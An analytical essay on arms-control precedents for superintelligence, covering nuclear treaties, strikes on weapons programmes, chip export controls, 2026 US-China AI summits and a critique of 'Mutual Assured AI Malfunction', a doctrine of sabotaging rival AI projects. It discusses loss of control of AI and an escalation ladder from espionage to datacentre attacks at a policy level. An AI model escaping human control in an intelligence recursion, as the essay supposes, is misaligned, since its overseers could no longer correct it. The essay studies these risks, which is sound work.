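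Conditions were unusually good for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Missile defence was expensive and worked badly, so neither country expected to win a race to build it, and neither had a large lead to give up. It also depended on radars the size of buildings, which took years to construct and had no civilian use. Satellites could detect these radars without inspections on the ground, and the treaty forbade both sides to interfere with the satellites. US satellites discovered an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down.

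The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences against smaller countries. The arms race continued under the treaty, with both sides adding warheads. The treaty left laboratory research largely unrestricted, because a defence that existed only in a laboratory could not protect anyone. A similar exception would defeat the purpose of a treaty on automated AI research, since an intelligence recursion would take place in the laboratory.

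### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A government that can neither trust nor inspect a rival's programme may try to destroy it, as Israel did in Iraq and Syria, and as Israel and the United States did in Iran.

| Attack | What it hit | How long it delayed the programme | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, June 1981 | The French-built Osirak reactor, before it began operating | Iraq never got plutonium for a bomb from it | A secret effort to enrich uranium, still unfinished at the 1991 Gulf War |
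| Syria, September 2007 | A reactor at Al Kibar, near completion | Apparently for good | Syria denied that it was a reactor and did not retaliate |
| Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and a nuclear complex at Isfahan | American estimates ranged from a few months to two years | Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors, and the United States and Israel attacked again in 2026 |

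The attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor may have made the Iraqi government more determined to build a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb without firmly deciding to make one. After the attack, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret weapons programme. Foreign governments missed much of it, and it ended only because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed and had to let in UN inspectors. Defenders of the attack can reply that Iraq would have been more dangerous in 1991 if it had also had a working reactor. Both claims may be true, since an attack can block one route to a bomb and still make a government want one more.

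Syria was an easier target because its programme depended on one building, which it had probably built with North Korean help and could not easily replace. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, which let the Syrian government pretend that nothing important had happened.

Iran's programme was harder to stop than Syria's because Iran had spread its work across several sites and could make its own centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. After the attack, inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs with further enrichment. Supporters of MAIM nevertheless cite Iran as a precedent. AI research looks more like Iran's programme than Syria's, because it depends on widely shared knowledge and on equipment that a company can spread across many sites.

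None of the three countries had nuclear weapons or could do comparable damage in return. Governments have been more careful with large countries. In 1963 American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together, but the Soviet leadership was not interested. President Johnson's advisers decided in September 1964 that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the next month. In 1969 the Soviet Union asked how Americans would react if it bombed China's nuclear sites, but it did not attack either. The condition for preventive war predicts this caution, since fewer gains are worth a fight as the expected damage rises.

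### Why inspections can be worse than no agreement

Rivals seldom agree not to build weapons, even though such agreements could often save them money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because an agreement needs inspections that reveal enough to catch a cheat but not so much that they help an enemy win a war. No agreement is possible if catching a cheat requires access to more places than a country can show an enemy without becoming too easy to attack.

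Iraq in the 1990s shows how inspections meant to verify disarmament can also expose a state to attack. Its government had destroyed most of its banned weapons but still obstructed UN inspectors, partly because it feared they would help the United States find and kill its leaders. The fear was reasonable, since American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi security services, and the United States bombed Iraq in December 1998, within hours of the inspectors' departure. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem between the great powers before the Second World War and between the superpowers during the Cold War. These three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

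The Baruch Plan would have revealed bombing targets in the Soviet Union when only the United States had atomic bombs, because it would have put foreign managers in Soviet mines and factories. The two countries could verify the ABM Treaty without showing each other anything new, because satellites could observe the radars from outside.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend this theory in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to explain why some technologies are harder to control. They ask how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating, which raises m. If the technology is deeply integrated, each visit exposes more unrelated secrets, which lowers n. The table roughly applies these two questions to the cases above and to the Non-Proliferation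 Treaty of 1968.

| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Place in the wider economy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defences | Easy | None | ABM Treaty, checked by satellite |
| Nuclear material | Hard at some stages | A small number of plants | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspections |
| Biological agents | Hard | Medicine and farming | Biological Weapons Convention, without inspections |
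| Advanced AI | Hard | Almost everywhere | None |

In their chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and it is deeply built into both the economy and the armed forces. The same algorithm can plan deliveries for a supply chain or coordinate a swarm of drones. To find out which it was for, inspectors might have to see the code, the training data and the places where an army uses it, which could reveal commercial secrets and military weaknesses.

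Vaynman and Volpe compare AI to the internal combustion engine, which changed almost every weapon without being a weapon itself. A ban on military engines would have required a way to tell them apart from tractor engines. They think governments could deliberately make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by requiring it to use distinct hardware, and they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce the distinction.

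This would help with drones but not much with automated AI research, where the dangerous use is itself civilian. An AI company trying to build a better chatbot could start an intelligence recursion without any military purpose. Inspectors would have to tell different kinds of research apart inside the same company. Counting chips would reveal less than reading code, but a government that is behind may not want its rival to know even how many chips it has.

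### Keeping chips from a rival

American policy on AI chips resembles the attempt to buy up the world's uranium. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month the Commerce Department banned sales to China of the fastest AI chips and of advanced equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed just within the limits, and the department tightened the rules in October 2023.

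President Trump partly reversed this policy in December 2025 by agreeing to sales of Nvidia's H200. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the conditions set in January. The American government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. By the Beijing summit in May, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to a Reuters report that the paper cites.

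At about 40% of their rated speed, 75,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations in roughly 40 days. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. One approved buyer could therefore have trained a model on the same scale as a leading American company's, although it would also have needed chips for experiments.

Chinese companies made little use of the permission. They had received no H200s by late May, and in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). American and Chinese explanations differ. Trump said that China wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan University adds that routing the chips through the United States made China worry about tampering and hidden access, and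 that paying the fee would mean accepting American authority over its supply chain. Chinese companies already held more than 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025.

China's response weakens the theory that only a shortage of chips keeps it out of a race to superintelligence. A government that expected such a race to end within two years would probably have taken the chips and worried about independence later. China instead accepted slower progress to secure a supply that no foreign government could cut off, which makes sense if it expects the competition to last for decades. But a government that seriously feared sabotaged chips might have made the same choice even if it expected superintelligence soon.

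On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted advanced chips, including those in overseas datacentres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Renting lets a company train a model without importing chips. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in making its own. Groves made a similar estimate about the Soviet Union and uranium, though ore is much easier to find than an advanced chip factory is to build.

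U.S. export controls on chips are an attempt to stay ahead of China. They do not limit what American companies may build, so they give China no reason to limit its own AI development.

### What the summits of 2026 covered

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the talks failed because the two sides came to discuss different things. He writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the United States sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted American export controls lifted. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then let the talks lapse until 2026.

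The table lists what the two governments or news reports said about AI at each of the three summits that followed.

| Summit | Subjects made public | Automated AI research | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | New talks on AI; reportedly unexpected AI behaviour, autonomous weapons and misuse of open-source tools | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for reporting incidents | Not mentioned | Only as the American name for AI |
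| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails"; people involved in military decisions; testing of new models | Not mentioned | Reportedly discussed, but not defined |

Neither government published an agenda for the talks agreed in Beijing. The three subjects in the table come from American media reports, which The Wire China notes were not officially confirmed. "Unexpected behaviour" is the closest of the three to loss of control. Bessent described the narrower aim of keeping the best models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Both governments can easily support this, since neither wants terrorists to have such models and neither would have to limit its own. The same kind of shared interest made a ban on biological weapons possible.

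In September the American and Chinese governments created what the White House called a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese statement, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but says "AI" wherever the American text says "SI", so the word superintelligence is in the agreement only because Trump had renamed the whole technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report through the new channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described a summit without major breakthroughs, although the two sides also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

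Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue before the Shenzhen summit, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Singer had recommended starting with tests, but advised each side to withhold some things, such as the prompts it uses to make a model reveal sensitive information. Even talks about safety tests therefore face the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

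After meeting Xi, Trump said that the two "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", but as jacquesthibs notes, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that Trump described a shared interest in superintelligence, but that the two leaders did not go into what it meant. They may have meant AI in general.

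The most specific result was an agreement that people should take part in any major military decision that uses AI. It extends the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons to other forces. Bessent insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why the two leaders could agree on it. Generals in both countries want to stay in command of their own weapons, so they give up little by making the promise. No one knows how to verify it, either. An army could assign an officer to approve attacks that an AI had chosen, and other countries could not tell whether the officer really decided anything.

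No public account of these meetings mentions automated AI research, even though American companies were already reporting how much of their own research AI was doing. The leaders may have discussed it in private. But a limit on such research would restrict the best companies in both countries, whereas everything the leaders announced leaves those companies free to continue.

The new channel could still lead to further agreements. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, which limited no weapons. Less than two months later, they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. However, they had come close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis the year before, and the governments that share the new channel have not yet had a comparable scare over AI.

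### A request to stop one kind of research

According to reports in December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times article, based on unnamed sources, which says the agency also asked the companies to leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the NSA.

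*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a similar account and adds Google to the companies that had reported unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

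Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. But they defended the research, saying that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their statement did not mention a pause, and the NSA then disputed the reports that it had asked for one, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

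It is uncertain whether the NSA made the request, and more uncertain whether anyone obeyed it. If the reports are right, the government wanted to decide who had the capability, not to abolish it. The American nuclear law of 1946 was similar: it kept atomic secrets in government hands and cut off even Britain, a partner in building the bomb. A foreign government would have no reason to see such a pause as restraint, because the NSA could use the results to read its messages.

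Secrecy can also reveal a discovery. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Anthropic and OpenAI withhold the method in their statement, but every other laboratory can learn from it that there is something to find.

Cryptography is an easier case than superintelligence because a defence already exists, whereas nobody has a comparable way to protect a country from a superintelligence. New standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. The two companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027. A short pause would give everyone else time to do the same, after which the dangerous research would matter much less.

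The episode shows that a government can influence unreleased AI quickly and without a law. VandeHei writes that the administration has privately "rejected or pulled back several models". If that is true, the United States already has some of the power it would need to slow automated research at home. But secret decisions would not reassure China, because China could not see them.

### Where the analogies break down

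Agreement on AI looks harder to reach than it was in the nuclear and biological cases. Governments owned the weapons in almost every case, and Nixon could end the American biological programme by giving an order. Companies own the most advanced AI and need to keep improving it to attract customers and investors. No country's economy suffered because it gave up anthrax bombs or missile defence radars, but a country that strictly limited AI would also give up new medicines and cheaper software.

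Governments may also have less time to agree on limits for AI than they had for nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty 27 years after Hiroshima, when both had long experience of nuclear crises and had learned to count each other's missiles. An atomic bomb cannot design a better bomb, so the American lead did not grow by itself between 1945 and 1949. If automated AI research turned a six-month lead into one worth several years, governments would have to negotiate limits and learn to verify them before anyone had seen a superintelligence.

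Superintelligence also differs from the atomic bomb in the danger it poses to its builder, and this could make agreement easier. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They checked this with known physics, found that it would not happen and went ahead. An AI company cannot do a similar calculation to find out whether it will lose control of a superintelligence. In 1946 each government feared what the other would do with a working bomb, but did not have to fear that the other's test would accidentally destroy both countries.

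No pair of rivals has negotiated over a weapon that both believed might kill its owner, so the poor record of arms control may understate the chances of an agreement on superintelligence. But this difference helps only if leaders on both sides believe in the danger. Biological weapons seemed easy to give up because leaders doubted their value, and the ABM Treaty became possible once the Soviet government accepted an argument it had first rejected. Xi has warned of losing control of AI, while Trump has dismissed such warnings.

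## Deterring superintelligence by threatening sabotage

Two states that cannot agree to hold back from building superintelligence might still restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Such threats could plausibly slow a rival, but they are much less likely to stop a government determined to build a superintelligence. The most stable version of the arrangement also needs the kind of inspections that states have rarely accepted.

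### How the threat is meant to work

Because a rival's project threatens a state whether it succeeds or gets out of control, Hendrycks and colleagues expect that state to act before the project is finished. They call an attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack" and describe a ladder of increasingly serious steps:

1. espionage, to learn what the rival is building
2. covert sabotage, which makes a project fail or disappoint without an obvious culprit
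3. open cyberattacks on datacentres or the systems that support them
4. physical attacks on datacentres
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, because AI projects are exposed to the quieter methods. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in large, hot buildings that are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could bury its datacentres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also interfere during construction.

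Rivals most want to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems automate AI research, because it could lead to either dominance or a loss of control. They would not sabotage consumer AI services.

Nuclear deterrence needed careful upkeep, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same of MAIM. Their paper and the later defence of it recommend that states:

- explain the ladder to each other, so that nobody mistakes a small attack for the start of a war
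- keep discussing which projects they would consider intolerable
- develop cyberattacks good enough to make missiles unnecessary
- build large datacentres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people
- avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as a threat
- accept inspections, perhaps with AI's help, that tell dangerous projects from harmless ones

MAIM is meant as a temporary arrangement that gains time for countries to reach an agreement. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues allow for a slow recursion later, once relations have improved, supervised by several countries that have negotiated how to share the benefits.

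### Preventing a project and punishing an attack

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment. A country that launches its missiles can expect to lose its own cities, even if its attack succeeds. MAIM relies on the threat of making the project itself fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. David Abecassis explains the difference in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Denial is often considered more stable and less provocative than punishment, but it may not be enough unless failure is almost guaranteed.

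The timing also differs, because a nuclear power responds after it is attacked, while a state under MAIM has to act first, based on a forecast of what its rival's project will become. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and argue that AI mostly lacks them. The table gives the main features.

| | Nuclear attack | Rival AI project |
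|---|---|---|
| What calls for a response | A launch | No single event |
| Warning | Missiles are visible in flight | A project may be hidden or misjudged |
| Who is responsible | Usually clear | Possibly unclear |
| Whether the response works | Very likely | Uncertain, since a state can rebuild datacentres or move the work |
| Shared understanding | Strong | Little so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the standards of a different kind of deterrence. They are right that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because sabotage stops a project whether or not the victim learns who did it. They are also right that it does not depend on weapons that survive a first strike, because nobody is retaliating.

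Their reply does not address the lack of a clear trigger, the lack of warning or the doubt about whether sabotage works. These problems matter more to a state that must act in advance than to one that has already been attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja note that nuclear deterrence has survived even when its assumptions were under strain. But it had a large margin for error, since a single surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities. A saboteur who disabled most of a rival's datacentres might only delay it.

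### Description and advice

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes" the position of the leading AI powers. Their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says more cautiously that "we may soon enter" such a situation. They also deny advocating attacks. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the paper was predicting or recommending MAIM, and a reader who defended MAIM in the comments agreed that the paper could have been clearer.

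In a later review of the debate, Delaney separated the prediction from the recommendation. The prediction is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because China will threaten or attack its projects. The recommendation is that the two countries should advance slowly together, with the threat of sabotage still in place. Either could be right without the other, since sabotage might be likely but disastrous, or a good policy that no government adopts.

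Only some of the conditions for deterrence are already in place. States probably can spy on and damage each other's AI projects today, but deterrence also requires the other side to know about the threat and take it seriously. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why there were no visible threats or sabotage beyond export controls, and the announcements from the three summits of 2026 contained no such threat either. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it probably would not publish if it expected a foreign attack at that point. Covert sabotage may be happening, but it does not deter victims who mistake it for bad luck.

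Delaney estimated how likely the prediction is by breaking it into three steps, each of which assumes the ones before it.

| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

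Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 51% if each step had an 80% chance and 13% if each had 50%.

The predicted delay is also only six months, about as long as the present American lead. It would reassure China about American dominance but do little to prevent a loss of control. It might even make a loss of control more likely, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, competitors take fewer precautions when the race is closer.

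### What a foreign government could see

To sabotage a dangerous project in time, a state has to know it exists. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can detect such projects in time. Governments can count chips and datacentres, but these counts are a poor guide to progress from better algorithms. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress may also come in sudden bursts and may be spread across many companies and sites.

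A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. It might also miss a new design that let its rival pull ahead. Arnold fears that each side would strike early because it expected the other to strike on suspicion.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM's inspections are meant to reduce the problem. They are right that states would be afraid anyway. But if crossing a line brings an attack, developers also have a strong reason to hide how close they are to it. Arnold expects states to spread false information to make themselves look further behind than they are. Unless projects benefit from being open, the threat of sabotage will make them harder to monitor.

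Even with help from Anthropic's staff, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign government is unlikely to do better, but it might more easily discover that thousands of AI agents were running a laboratory with hardly anyone directing them, especially while the laboratory's security is poor.

Arnold thinks American companies are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, which have close ties to a government that can watch its own people with few legal limits. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but these reveal less about work in progress. If China could see American projects while the United States couldn't see Chinese ones, only China could effectively threaten sabotage.

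### A red line inside a laboratory

Abecassis sets out seven conditions for deterrence, including that a state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line, and that its rivals can monitor the line and communicate it clearly. A red line at an intelligence recursion seems to meet the first of these by definition, but research would be automated gradually. A rival prepared to attack once AI did 100% of the research would have to decide what to do at 60%, 80% and 95%. Each step would look too small to justify an attack, a problem strategists call "salami slicing".

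Drawing the line earlier, at models that are capable of a recursion, does not help much. Training a model to write better software also makes it better at AI research, whether or not the company intends this. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it further after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws likewise rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft entering a NATO country's airspace. Nobody has announced exactly when NATO would shoot one down, but Russia would probably take more risks if it knew that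 NATO never would.

These examples show that a threat can work even when its exact threshold is vague. But in each of them, both sides can see what has happened. A blackout is obvious, and radar can detect an aircraft. The shift from mostly to fully automated research happens inside a company, and even the company's own managers may not notice when it happens. A government can be vague about how it would respond, but it still needs good evidence of what its rival has done.

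Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres, which outsiders can observe far more easily. But an early line would also restrict ordinary AI. A threat to attack a datacentre because of its size may also be hard to believe when the building serves banks and hospitals. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may be necessary and think inspections could support them.

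### How long a rival would have

Even a clear red line is useless if superintelligence follows within days of crossing it. Abecassis warns that recursive AI improvement could happen too fast for rivals to identify and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. The shortage of chips for experiments makes the slower pace more likely.

But escalating in steps also takes time. Suppose that a state needs two months to confirm that its rival has begun a recursion. It then spends a month each on covert sabotage, an open cyberattack and a final warning, none of which has much effect. In those five months, the rival would make more than four years of progress if its research were running at ten times its old pace, or ten months of progress at twice the old pace.

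Gradual escalation is therefore practical at the speed METR has measured so far, but much less so at the speeds that could turn a small lead into dominance. A state that expected a very fast recursion would be tempted to skip the early steps and start with an attack it was sure would work. This weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's repeated defence that a state can use small attacks to show what it will not tolerate before anyone resorts to large ones.

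Delaney points out that if recursion is slow enough, China can keep up and has no reason to attack. MAIM therefore needs a recursion that is fast enough to frighten a rival but still leaves the rival time to act.

### What a sabotaged state would lose

In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that even a credible threat might not deter a state. They write, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that halting AI development would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". The state loses its programme in both cases, so it may as well try. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that states will race even when disaster is likely because they regard defeat as worse.

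A simple calculation shows how much the threat has to achieve. Let V be what a state gains if its project succeeds, K what it loses if sabotage stops the project, and s the chance that sabotage works. Compared with holding back, racing is worth (1 − s)V − sK. The threat deters a state only if

s > V/(V + K).

The table uses invented numbers, with V set at 100.

| Loss if sabotage works (K) | Chance of success needed to deter |
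|---|---|
| 10 | 91% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 20% |

Sabotage must be almost certain to work if it is to deter a state that risks only the money it has spent on a project that might let it dominate the world. A rival with less reliable methods must threaten losses as large as the prize. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion, arguing that MAIM would probably have to threaten a state's other assets or a wider war. That would turn it into deterrence by punishment, the more dangerous kind.

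The RAND paper overstates its case a little. A company that holds back can keep its datacentres and go on selling the AI it has, whereas a company that suffers a serious attack may lose both. Abecassis also notes that governments often avoid risks that a calculation like the one above would favour. Leaders who think they might lose control of the AI also see less to gain from building it. The threat therefore works best on governments already inclined to be careful.

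Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might choose safer methods if a recursion would provoke attacks. And if it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These points are reasonable, but they support the claim that MAIM could slow and shape a project, which is weaker than the claim of deterrence in the article's title. For the stronger claim, they say only that they do not believe a state would race regardless of the consequences in the face of such a response.

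There is little evidence about how well sabotage would work. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued more slowly. This resembles the mutual sabotage that Root's simplest game predicts. Abecassis had not seen a session in which espionage, cyberattacks or physical strikes stopped AI development. But the people who run an exercise usually decide how much damage an attack does, so these results partly reflect their assumptions.

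### Whether leaders would see the danger

Wildeford and Delaney give two reasons why states might never make the threat. One is that a lead in AI may not be decisive. A defender of MAIM replied beneath their article that this is compatible with the theory, which says that states will attack because of a large gap in capability, so they have less reason to attack if the gap stays small. This is a good answer about dominance, but it doesn't address the danger of losing control, since two countries with equally advanced AI could both lose control of it.

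The other reason is that leaders may not recognise a decisive lead until it is too late. Hendrycks and Khoja think national security agencies will recognise it in time. These agencies' job is to spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, even when the stakes are low. Many American analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts do too.

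That is convincing for espionage and preparation, but an attack on another nuclear power, unlike those, needs approval from a president who believes in superintelligence. The evidence from Chinese writing is mixed. Military scholars have taken AGI seriously as a weapon, but the security minister left superintelligence out of a list of dangers. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they could be caught unprepared if it happened.

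American politics may be changing this. Under MAIM, leaders who believe that the winner of the AI race will dominate have a motive for sabotage, even if they don't believe that AI could escape human control. A Chinese leader who took Trump's remarks about the race literally would have that motive.

Wildeford and Delaney also point out that governments regard training an AI as normal business but firing missiles at a datacentre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such norms can change quickly when the strategic situation changes, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

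In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and another site in Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private datacentres. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of dozens more facilities belonging to American companies. Datacentres are evidently no longer off limits in wartime. But Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so its strikes are weak evidence about whether China would attack American soil in peacetime.

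### Self-defence and the risk of war

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one using coercion, and that its rivals are only trying to preserve a balance of power.

Their answer is strongest when a government openly seeks dominance or its project endangers everyone, and weaker when a company automates its research to sell a better product. The company's government would not think it had threatened anybody, and would see the sabotage as an attack on its territory. What happened next would depend less on the attacker's moral case than on how the victim's leaders understood the attack.

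The risk of retaliation makes the threat of sabotage hard to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same policy to show that vague threats can deter, but the example also weakens their argument, because if fear of American retaliation has kept rivals from attacking the power grid, it could keep them from attacking datacentres too.

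A leading state could deliberately make retaliation more likely. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would promise a massive response to any sabotage, protect its AI projects and make its progress hard for rivals to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. The defender of MAIM who replied to them agreed that this was a plausible, though destabilising, way to escape the arrangement, and the theory includes nothing that would prevent the stronger side from trying it.

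People disagree about the risk of war partly because they disagree about what kind of attack MAIM involves. A preemptive attack targets an enemy who is about to strike, while a preventive one targets a more distant danger. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* treats it as a threat of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead. Mazarr's description fits better, except perhaps in the last weeks of a recursion, because a state would have to attack before the superintelligence existed. Iran is also a poor guide to how a nuclear power would respond.

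Countries other than the United States and China further complicate deterrence. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot compete by building its own. Russia also has little AI industry for anyone to sabotage in return, so the threat would not be mutual. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country in Russia's position might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. If any of several nuclear powers may attack when it feels threatened, the most fearful of them could start a war.

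The best defence of MAIM is Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that states will be tempted to attack each other's projects whether or not anyone approves, so it is better to give them rules. This is a strong reason to discuss red lines and build datacentres away from cities, which could prevent misunderstandings and save lives. The argument is weaker when used to justify developing better means of sabotage or leaving datacentres exposed. Those measures are supposed to manage the temptation to attack, but they make an attack easier.

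### Smaller training runs, buried datacentres and copied models

MAIM relies on AI projects being too large to hide and too fragile to protect, but better algorithms are reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. If that requirement keeps falling sixfold each year, a training run that now occupies 75,000 chips would need 12,500 after one year and about 2,100 after two, which a state could hide far more easily.

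More efficient training would hide a single training run sooner than it would hide a recursion. A state attempting a recursion would need chips for thousands of automated researchers and their experiments as well as for the final training run, and it would use any savings to do more research. The leader's project would probably stay large, because limiting it to a small, secret cluster would make it much slower. States that are behind could exploit more efficient training more easily, by reproducing what the leader had already done. A defender of MAIM suggests that states might agree to keep their computing power in a few large sites even after they no longer needed to, but that would require a treaty.

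Protecting datacentres would cost several hundred billion dollars, which no longer looks as prohibitive as it did in early 2025 because American companies now plan to spend trillions. Time is still a serious obstacle. If an ordinary datacentre takes a year to build, a buried one would take three to five years, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027. A state that started building now would probably finish too late for the first recursion, although not for later ones.

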